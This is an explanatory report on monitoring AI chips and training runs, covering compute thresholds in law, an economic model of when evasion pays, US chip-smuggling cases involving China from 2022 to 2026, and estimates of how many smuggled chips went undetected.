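# How evaders adapt to monitoring of AI chips and training runs

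## What can be monitored, and the three ways an evader can respond

Compute monitoring means finding out who holds advanced AI chips and what those chips are computing. The monitor may be a regulator, a cloud company, or a state checking whether another state is keeping an agreement. An evader is any person, company or state that tries to hide chips or computation from the monitor. The subject matters more than it did a few years ago because several governments now attach legal duties to AI models based on how much computation went into them, and the United States restricts exports of the best chips.

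AI chips are used for training and inference. A training run builds or updates a model by adjusting its internal numbers (the parameters) until the model predicts its data well. Inference uses the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second.

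Chips differ in speed, so it is convenient to count them in H100-equivalents, named after a data-centre chip that Nvidia began selling in 2022. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) report in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the largest cluster they knew of in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 H100s and closely related H200s. Its theoretical peak was 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 10^15 per chip. At that speed, a single H100 would need some 3,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in three American state laws. The unit is rough because a chip's speed depends on the number format, and because the count leaves out memory and the links between chips, which also affect training.

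### Why a large training run leaves traces

Few companies make AI chips. In Pilz and colleagues' data, Nvidia's V100 accounted for more than 90% of installed performance between 2019 and 2021, and its H100 accounted for more than half by July 2024, with AMD and Google holding minority shares. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of these chips for the firms that design them. A monitor can therefore use the records of a handful of companies to start counting chips.

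Large clusters also need a great deal of electricity. Colossus, whose hardware cost about $7 billion, drew about 300 MW, as much as 250,000 households. That is roughly 1.5 kW per chip, and nearly all of it leaves the building as heat. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that developers cannot hide frontier-scale data centres, because monitors can track them through the power grid and satellite images.

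Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the leading clusters doubled every year from 2019 to 2025, which made the biggest sites easier to see. But performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, a fixed amount of computing needs about a quarter less power each year, and after five years it needs less than a quarter of the original power. Over time, a rule with a fixed FLOP threshold therefore applies to runs with a fainter physical trace.

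An evader with fewer chips can reach the same total compute, but needs proportionally more time. Suppose a run lasts 90 days and achieves a third of its chips' theoretical peak performance, though real runs vary. A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes about 3,900 H100s and 6 MW, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 39,000 H100s and nearly 60 MW. These figures agree with the working definition of large-scale use in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which is thousands of AI chips for multiple months.

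None of this gives a monitor a complete picture. Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public records, and estimate that they captured only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They found only about half of the clusters behind the 25 largest known training runs. Much of the rest presumably belongs to firms that had no duty to announce it, so a cluster's absence from the public record is weak evidence that someone is hiding it. A monitor also can't tell from a large power draw what the chips are doing, since companies have built many clusters to run finished models for users.

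### From the chip factory to the finished model

A monitor can look for evidence at seven points: the chip factory, the sale, the shipment, the building, the cluster, the workload and the finished model. Factory output gives the total number of chips made, sales records identify the buyers, and customs and delivery records show the destinations. At these first three points, the likely evader is a reseller who buys chips for a permitted customer but supplies them to a forbidden one, which is called diversion. US prosecutors have brought a series of diversion cases over chips bound for China. A state that makes its own chips can avoid foreign sales records.

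The chips are then installed in a data center, which needs land, cooling, and a grid connection or generators. Fast network links join them into a cluster, and a government may require the owner to register clusters above a certain size. Scher and colleagues have proposed registration above 16 H100-equivalents, far below any threshold in present law. The possible evaders at this stage are companies and states, because few others can pay for a large site.

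The workload, meaning the computation itself, is harder to observe from outside. If a cloud provider owns the chips, the provider is the natural monitor, and a customer can evade it by misdescribing a job or dividing it among accounts. If the owner of the chips is also the user, a monitor needs the owner's consent, or a device in or near the chips, to learn anything detailed.

The chain ends with a model that people can test. Tests reveal the model's abilities but little about how much computation went into training it. Regulators mostly depend on the developer for that figure, and the large developers generally keep it secret for competitive reasons.

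Baker and colleagues arrange the problem differently, around what the evader has declared. A monitor must check that declared uses of computing are what the owner says they are. It must also check that there are no undeclared uses, either inside known data centres or in hidden ones. They list six sources of evidence:

- security features built into the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that record physical quantities such as power use
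- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work by states

The last three need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect evaders will be able to get round the chip features, taps and sensors until there is substantial further research. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* reviews ten methods and sorts them by the access they need, from those a state can use without the other side's permission to those that depend on special rules for hardware.

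Evidence from one point on the chain can also be used to check evidence from another. If a factory shipped 100,000 chips and inspectors can find only 90,000 in registered buildings, the monitor has reason to ask where the other 10,000 are, even though nobody has seen a hidden site. This check works only if the monitor covers a great many owners. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably hold less than half of the world's AI compute.

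### The compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is a quantity of training FLOP or chip capacity above which a rule applies. The thresholds that governments have written into law so far look like this:

| Rule | Training threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | In effect from October 2023; rescinded January 2025 |
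| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Signed December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Signed July 2026; most duties start 1 January 2028 |

The 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above its threshold to the federal government and to disclose their security practices. President Trump rescinded it on taking office. His order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme and rules out mandatory licensing. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* describes the scheme's trigger as a classified test of a model's hacking ability, with no FLOP figure.

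In Europe the threshold identifies general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose developers must evaluate their safety, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that this year's amendments, which postponed other parts of the Act, still allow the Commission to fine model providers from August.

The Californian law counts "integer or floating-point operations", according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, so a developer gains nothing by switching to whole-number arithmetic. Most of the law's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It counts affiliates together, which makes it harder to get under that threshold by splitting up a company. Illinois uses the same revenue test.

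*Training Compute Thresholds (2024)* argues that a threshold should work as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The developer's obligations should then depend on evaluations. Even as a filter, a fixed threshold becomes less selective as computing gets cheaper, because more models exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028.

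Some of the best models fall below the higher threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site ITHome also reports, in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

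On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) took this as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since unmonitored clusters might soon supply enough computing for dangerous models. Another user replied that "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models used more computing. That is a fair point about this year's models, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about future models if algorithms keep improving.

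### Three ways to respond

An evader who faces a monitor can do three things, often in combination.

An evader can accept slower or more expensive computing. A developer may use slower chips, smaller sites or a longer run because these attract less attention, and a buyer may pay a smuggler's markup. Physical facts largely determine how much slower or more expensive the computing becomes. For example, chips in separate places have to exchange data over slower links than chips in one hall.

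An evader can continue the forbidden activity but conceal the buyer, the building or the nature of the computation, so that the monitor is less likely to recognise it. Concealment usually has its own drawbacks, and it requires people to keep quiet.

An evader can also shift to another margin, which means moving to an unwatched or permitted activity that serves the same end. For example, it can rent computing abroad instead of buying restricted chips. The way regulators count FLOP also leaves room for such shifts. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training (the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text) made up 90–99% of training computation when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also rely on later training stages, synthetic data and distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, and existing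 rules often leave these out of the count. A developer who moves effort into them may be breaking no rule and may not intend to evade any.

Other metrics have the same weakness. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested that laboratories pace themselves by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Under a limit on loss alone, laboratories could still increase the amount of reinforcement learning.

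Structuring, which means splitting one large activity into parts that each stay below a reporting threshold, combines all three responses. Each part is permitted on its own, the parts together cost more than the single activity would, and the evader has to hide that they belong together.

### When evasion pays

The economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime suggests a simple rule for when an evader will go ahead. Evasion pays if

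G > C + p × F

where G is the gain from evading compared with obeying, C is the extra cost, p is the chance of detection over the whole life of the activity, and F is the penalty on detection. The rule treats the evader as indifferent to risk. One that fears a large loss will hold back sooner.

The terms vary greatly from rule to rule. Violations of the Californian law carry penalties of up to $1 million, which is small compared with hardware worth billions, but G is also small because obeying mostly means publishing documents and reporting incidents. The European maximum for model providers is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under an outright ban or an export control, G can be very large. For a state that breaks an agreement, F is the other parties' response, such as dropping their own restraint, rather than a fine.

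The chance of detection grows with time. If a monitor has a chance q of finding a site in any one month, the site survives that month with probability 1 − q. If the months are independent, it survives n of them with probability (1 − q)^n, and the chance that the monitor finds it at some point is

p = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose a hidden site has a 0.5% chance of being discovered each month. Its chance of discovery is about 6% over one year (1 − 0.995^12) and 26% over five years. Ten such sites add up to 120 site-months in a year, which gives the monitor about a 45% chance of finding at least one.

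In this example, whose dollar figures are also invented, evasion gains $200 million, adds $60 million in costs and carries a $1 billion penalty if detected. With a single site, evasion is profitable for a one-year project, because the extra cost plus a 6% chance of the penalty comes to an expected cost of about $120 million. It stops being profitable once the detection probability p passes 14%, which takes about 30 months. With ten sites and the same extra cost, evasion is unprofitable even for one year.

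With half as many chips, a run takes twice as long. If the monthly chance of discovery also halves, the evader gains almost nothing, because 0.25% a month for two years again gives about 6%. A smaller site helps only if the monthly chance of discovery falls faster than the site's size, for instance because its power draw becomes too small for a monitor to distinguish from ordinary industry.

Independence is the weak assumption. A monitor who has looked at a building once and dismissed it is less likely to look again, and some sites may be hidden too well ever to be found. If half of all sites face a 1% monthly chance of detection and the other half face none, the average starts at the same 0.5%, but the monitor will never find more than half of them. Assuming independence can also underestimate detection when one discovery leads to the next, through a shared supplier or a member of staff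 who talks. A monitor can raise q by accusing people on thinner evidence, but this also raises the false-alarm rate, the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags.

An evader also compares breaking the rule with the legal alternatives. Suppose a permitted substitute in the invented case, such as rented computing, would net $50 million. Hiding the site for a year would net about $80 million after costs and expected penalties, so the evader hides it. If better monitoring doubles the chance of detection to 12%, hiding would net only about $20 million, and the evader switches to the substitute. The monitor then finds fewer violations, but the evader still gains $50 million, compared with the $80 million it expected from hiding.

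## Smuggling of controlled chips to China, 2022 to 2026

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and a smuggling trade soon developed. The resulting court cases and investigations are the fullest public record of how evaders respond to monitoring. That record overrepresents failed schemes because it mostly describes smugglers who were caught.

### The controls and the countries they left open

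On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced export licence requirements for advanced chips and computers containing them. According to a Department of Justice court filing, the aim was to limit China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development. Nvidia responded with chips whose performance fell just below the limits. A year later, BIS lowered the limits to cover these chips (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). It also extended the controls to Middle Eastern countries and to the overseas offices of companies headquartered in China.

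After October 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to buy the best chips, but a Singaporean company did not. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* notes that this licence-free trade lasted for more than two years. A smuggler therefore needed a buyer with no visible tie to China, in a country where the seller did not need a licence.

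The Biden administration tried to end the arrangement in January 2025 with a worldwide licence requirement, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. By July, officials had drafted a narrower replacement covering Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand*. BIS did not issue a replacement until 16 November 2026.

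Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand all became top-ten importers of AI chips (*BIS Buys a New Toaster*, The National Law Review, 2026). Some of those chips probably went on to China. Many stayed in local data centres that rented computing to Chinese companies, a practice that appeared to be legal at the time. A monitor therefore can't work out from import figures alone how much smuggling took place.

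### The main cases

| Case | Goods | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Four people accused of exporting A100 chips | About 400 chips shipped; two further shipments stopped | Charged November 2025 |
| Hao Global, a Texas company | $160 million of H100 and H200 chips ordered; about $50 million reached China | Owner and company pleaded guilty October 2025 |
| Orders in the names of Thai companies | 750 servers, in an order worth about $170 million | Three people charged March 2026 |
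| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion bought by an intermediary; at least $510 million allegedly sent to China in April and May 2025 | Three people charged March 2026; one has pleaded guilty, one not guilty, one is a fugitive |
| Taiwanese case | Nvidia B300 chips | Nine people indicted September 2026 |
| Earthmade | Over $300 million of Nvidia servers | Charged October 2026 |
| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | Over $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips bought in two years | Under criminal investigation; no charges announced |

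Judging by the charges brought over time, the trade seems to have grown from hundreds of chips to thousands of servers. At first, small sellers dealt in a few chips at a time on an open grey market. Later, companies that looked legitimate placed orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The office of Senator Mike Rounds has cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with transactions above $100 million.

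But charging dates exaggerate the change. Prosecutors say both groups they charged in March 2026 began conspiring in 2023. The four people accused of illegally exporting A100s, which are older than H100s, allegedly shipped them between October 2024 and January 2025. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* reports that the four received a little over $3.8 million. Small and large smuggling operations therefore overlapped, and part of the apparent growth comes from the time it takes to build a large case.

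### Which checks failed

The simplest check is to have the buyer state who will use the goods and where. Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of Hao Global, acknowledged in writing that the chips had to stay in the United States unless the government licensed their export, then exported them with false shipping documents. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that his company had been inactive from its founding in 2014 until October 2024, when it began ordering chips from a vacant office suite. A signed promise does not stop a buyer who plans to break it, but checking the company's history would have given the supplier good reason to ask more questions.

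Physical enforcement did better. Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025. Prosecutors estimated that less than a third of the $160 million worth of chips that Hsu ordered or tried to order reached China. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* covers these guilty pleas. In a related investigation, an undercover agent watched workers put false labels on chips in a New Jersey warehouse, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. The two men charged in that investigation had not been convicted when prosecutors announced the case.

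Manufacturers and resellers investigate customers before they sell. In the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, prosecutors allege that three people ordered servers from a California hardware company in the names of Thai companies but intended them for China. Nvidia told CRN, for its article *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, that the would-be smugglers failed its checks and received no chips. If so, vetting stopped this attempt, but Nvidia's account covers only the attempts it noticed and doesn't show how many other smugglers passed its checks.

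**Site inspections.** The Supermicro case is more troubling for monitors because the alleged evaders prepared for an inspection and passed it. Supermicro, a large Californian maker of AI servers, is not a defendant, and prosecutors refer to it only as "the U.S. Manufacturer". In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors accuse Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, the sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun, of conspiring to send servers to China.

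According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, though press reports sometimes treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled. At the roughly $35,000 per chip that xAI paid for the hardware of its Colossus cluster, $510 million would buy about 14,500 H100s, more than three times the number needed to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The comparison is rough because some of the servers held newer chips that cost more and run faster.

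A Commerce Department officer came to inspect the servers in December 2025, about seven months later. Sun and another broker allegedly presented thousands of non-working servers in place of those that had gone to China, and Sun made false statements to the officer, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Cameras at the warehouse recorded the preparations, which provided evidence against the evaders, but too late to stop the shipments.

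Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to three conspiracy counts and to obstructing justice. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* notes that the charges against Liaw and Chang remain allegations. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for 2 November 2026. Chang is a fugitive. Later reporting identified the Chinese customer as Alibaba, which denies receiving the servers. Supermicro has denied any knowledge of the scheme and has cut ties with all three men.

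The seller's own staff are another weak point. If the allegations are true, a board member and a sales manager at the manufacturer were working with the smugglers, so the company's vetting of this buyer was unreliable. An outside monitor that depends on a manufacturer's records has the same problem.

Unlike Hao Global, Megaspeed runs real data centres, which are in Malaysia. Its purchases from Nvidia came to more than $4.8 billion over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. That month, US agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and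 Justice (2026). The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

Megaspeed denies diverting any chips. The suspicion rests on investigative reporting and the government's interest in the company, and no court has considered the matter. A company like Megaspeed is harder for a monitor to judge than a shell company because it has a legitimate reason to own thousands of chips. More than two years after the investigation opened, the government has not said publicly whether the chips in Megaspeed's buildings match its purchases.

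US prosecutors can't easily reach suspects who stay overseas, as Chang's disappearance shows. Taiwanese authorities have opened their own investigation and searched six people's homes and some Supermicro offices, though Supermicro disputes that a raid took place and says it gave investigators access. Soon afterwards, the Taiwanese authorities indicted nine more people over B300 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* mentions these indictments along with the arrest of a technology executive in California over $300 million of Nvidia servers. The Earthmade charges and the Taiwanese indictments are recent and untested in court, but they suggest that large orders kept attracting smugglers after the first convictions, or at least that prosecutors kept finding smugglers.

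### Licences for transit countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, closes much of the gap that the 2023 rules left. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries that BIS describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with measures ranging from import restrictions to tighter chip controls. The rule also restricts renting computing power to Chinese companies.

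Companies with US headquarters do not need the new licences if they meet reporting requirements, which are monthly according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The exemption spares the big American cloud companies a good deal of paperwork, but it rests on the assumption that an American address lowers the risk of diversion, even though Hao Global also had one.

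Under the old rules, a Malaysian buyer had to satisfy only the seller, who wanted to make the sale. Under the new requirement, it must also satisfy officials, who can compare its application with intelligence and with other companies' orders. This should make smuggling through the five countries harder, since a front company will face more scrutiny and wait longer for the chips. No one has yet had time to measure the effect.

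Smugglers may also move to countries outside the list. BIS first drafted the rule for two countries, and the final version covers five. Before its release, The Information reported that the rule would also cover Norway and South Africa, but Bloomberg's account of the final version mentions neither. How well the rule deters smuggling therefore depends partly on how quickly the Secretary adds countries when their imports start to climb.

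Transit countries can also add checks. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* reports that in July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to move high-performance US chips, even for shipments only passing through. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The two figures are more useful together, because a data centre that imported thousands of chips but draws little power has probably not installed them.

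On 23 November, the Commerce Department also put Megaspeed and six related firms on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which US suppliers generally can't sell without a licence. According to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*, officials cited a "significant risk" that the firms were or would become involved in diversion, which is a lower standard than proof that they diverted anything.

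Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, argues that the listing does almost nothing because it lacks the Footnote 4 designation, which would extend it to foreign-made goods produced with American technology. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate worldwide rule already covers the most advanced chips wherever they are made. Officials will also refuse licences for Megaspeed by default, whereas other firms in the region get an ordinary review. That seems right for the most advanced chips, but the listing can't have raised Megaspeed's costs by much, because Nvidia had stopped selling to it 17 months earlier.

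### Inspections and the capacity to investigate

The Supermicro case is the best public evidence of how much an inspection burdens an evader. The alleged scheme required thousands of dummy machines, a warehouse and people to prepare it. This was probably a small expense compared with the $510 million of servers. The greater burden may be the number of people who had to know, since each could later talk to investigators or be caught on camera.

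US authorities have also reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments, which would let them detect a diversion without visiting the buyer. Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggled chips. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* describes a proposal backed by members of Congress to track the locations of exported chips, and its supporters hope to add it to the annual defence bill.

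All of these measures depend on someone following up on the findings. The Commerce and Justice departments say that under the Trump administration they have charged 17 defendants in six investigations into semiconductor smuggling, and that export-control fines have risen eighteenfold compared with the Biden years. The fines figure covers all export controls, so it is weak evidence about chip enforcement.

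*Khanna Calls to Impeach Trump Commerce Secretary* (Common Dreams, 2026) relays a CBS News report of 3 December 2026, based on unnamed former officials, that there had been "50 or 60 investigations" into the transfer of Nvidia chips and that the Commerce Department cut them back after meetings with Nvidia executives. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, says he has nothing to hide and is due to testify on 17 December. If the report is accurate, smugglers were less likely to be detected over the past two years than the formal rules would suggest, and those with good contacts may have known it.

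### Rewards for informants

In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal chip exports. An informant whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open a secure reporting site within 120 days of the bill becoming law, start a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and update the informant every 30 days. The bill would also bar employers from punishing staff for lawful reports.

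The bill then went to the House of Representatives, where a bipartisan version had been waiting since December 2025 (Edwards 2025, *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Strengthen AI Chip Export Control Enforcement*). Informants can already use a Justice Department pilot programme for company insiders, which covers export violations, or sue under the False Claims Act, which mainly concerns fraud against the government (National Law Review, *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*). The bill would mainly add a dedicated scheme at the agency that enforces the chip rules, with fixed shares and deadlines.

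Rewards for reporting look well suited to large-scale smuggling, which needs brokers, warehouse workers, freight companies and sales staff. As an invented example, suppose 20 people know about a scheme and each has an independent 2% chance per year of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so within a year is about 33% (1 − 0.98^20). If a reward raises each person's chance to 5%, the total rises to about 64%. In practice, people who share the profits are not independent, but the example shows why a modest change in each person's incentives can matter a lot.

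Rewards would come from collected fines, and a shell company with an empty office may have nothing left to collect. Informants would then earn more by reporting rich, established companies than by reporting the disposable ones that smugglers can set up most easily. A minimum payment from public funds would fix this. No rewards have been paid under the bill yet, so there is no evidence on how smugglers would respond.

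### What smuggled chips cost

Reported resale prices in China are about 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. This markup is the most direct measure of the extra cost that the controls impose on Chinese buyers, and it gives some indication of how often smugglers expect to lose their goods.

Suppose a smuggler pays for every chip in advance, loses a share s of them to seizures, and sells the rest at m times the purchase price. Ignoring other costs, the smuggler breaks even when

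(1 − s) × m = 1, or s = 1 − 1/m

A smuggler who buys chips at the maker's price breaks even after losing a third of them if the rest sell for 1.5 times that price, or half if the rest sell for twice that price. The margin must also cover freight, bribes and the risk of prison, so the losses smugglers expect must be lower. If handling adds 20% to the purchase price, the break-even losses fall to 20% and 40%.

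Smugglers lose less money when a sale is stopped before they pay than when the chips are seized afterward. Hsu's company ordered or tried to order chips worth $160.8 million but paid $53 million, and about $50 million worth reached China. Most of the failed orders therefore probably cost him little. Monitoring that stops a sale before delivery still keeps the chips out of China, which is the main purpose of the controls.

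A buyer can afford the premium on smuggled chips if the computing is valuable enough. At Colossus's hardware cost per chip, the 3,900 H100s for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $140 million on the open market, and the premium would add $70 million to $140 million. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the premium would add $700 million to $1.4 billion. The buyer can use the same chips for years afterwards, so each model accounts for only a fraction of the premium. Buyers in China are also mostly out of reach of American courts, so the penalties fall on the brokers and sellers, who raise their prices to cover some of the risk.

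The premium is a poor guide to whether any particular measure worked, because it also moves with supply and demand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for exports of H200-class chips to China. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. Legal supply on that scale should make smuggled H100s and H200s cheaper even if enforcement is getting stricter. Smugglers still have a reason to bring in newer chips such as the B300, the subject of the Taiwanese indictments. Isolating the effect of the November licence rule would require prices for the same chip before and after it, and the rule is less than three weeks old.

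Nvidia has called building data centres from smuggled chips a losing proposition, technically and economically, because data centres need service and support that it provides only for authorised products. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has pointed out that one of its advanced systems weighs nearly 1.8 tonnes and won't fit in a backpack. The argument about support has some force, because chips fail and a buyer who can't return them must pay the smuggling premium again for each replacement.

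But the cases don't fit the rest of the argument well. The Supermicro indictment concerns complete servers, which buyers don't have to assemble, and heavy goods can be shipped as commercial freight. Buyers have also kept paying more than the maker's price, which they would be unlikely to do if the chips didn't work for them. Poor support makes smuggled computing more expensive than legal computing elsewhere, but a Chinese company is choosing between smuggled chips and the chips and rented computing it can get legally.

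For years Huang also said there was no evidence of diversion, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). He changed his position on 1 December 2026, in a closed hearing before two House committees, but lawmakers disagree about what he conceded. In the Irish Times' *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026), several say he conceded that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of the committees, told reporters that Huang acknowledged the diversion of American AI chips without specifically naming Nvidia's, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). The committees plan to release a transcript.

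Two days later, senators from both parties pressed Huang on smuggling and on Megaspeed at a public Senate hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his opening statement, Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, as quoted by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy*, 2026). His statement could be true even if many of Nvidia's chips reached China, because it covers only what Nvidia believed about its customers.

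## Estimating how many smuggled chips go undetected

To estimate how many smuggled chips reached China, researchers have to guess how much smuggling prosecutors and journalists never noticed, and their totals depend heavily on that guess. The most detailed attempt, *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the nonprofit research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

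### Counting the same chips at both ends

A chip smuggled into China has to leave the legal supply chain outside the country and then reach a buyer inside it. Epoch AI estimates the volume of smuggling separately at each of these points, and the two estimates should roughly agree.

The first count covers diversions that indictments and press investigations alleged for 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. It totals about 157,000 chips. Many were Nvidia B200s, which are about 2.5 times as fast as the older H100, so the total is 282,000 in H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case (141,000) and the Megaspeed case (111,000) make up nearly nine-tenths of that total. Courts had tested few of the allegations when the estimate appeared in April 2026.

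The model therefore discounts the reports. For Supermicro, it assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. For Megaspeed, it counts anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find in an audit. It then applies a further discount, assuming that the reports are about 80% accurate overall, and divides the result by the detection rate, the share of smuggled computing power that has come to light. It repeats the calculation many times with random values for each uncertain input (Monte Carlo simulation). The median result is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

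The second count multiplies the number of vendors in China by the chips each one sells. The approach comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In 2024, reporters found more than 70 distributors in one investigation and nearly 100 shops in another. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, each generally selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It raises that upper limit for the months of 2025 when the US banned the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China.

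The geometric midpoints of the 2024 ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips sold per vendor, or 120,000 chips in total. Assuming that 82% of chips pass through vendors, because some buyers arrange their own imports, raises the estimate to about 145,000. The full calculation also accounts for a few very large sellers and for the faster chips of 2025. It gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents over both years, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

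Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two counts, giving more weight to the diversion cases because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median, 660,000, is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions have a long tail of high values, which pushes up the median of the averaged draws.

Averaging also narrows the interval, because a high draw from one count is often averaged with a low draw from the other. This is reasonable if the two counts' errors are unrelated, but both counts rely on much of the same press coverage, and five cases appear in both lists. Assuming instead that one of the counts is right, with equal odds for each, gives a wider interval of about 200,000 to 1.9 million.

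### Why the detection rate matters so much

If K is the amount of smuggling that has been detected and d is the detection rate, the total amount smuggled is K / d. The table applies this formula to the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents. The last column instead starts from about 150,000, a rough application of the discounts above that takes the middle of the Supermicro and Megaspeed ranges and then 80% of the resulting total.

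| Detection rate | Total before discounts | Total after rough discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 600,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 250,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

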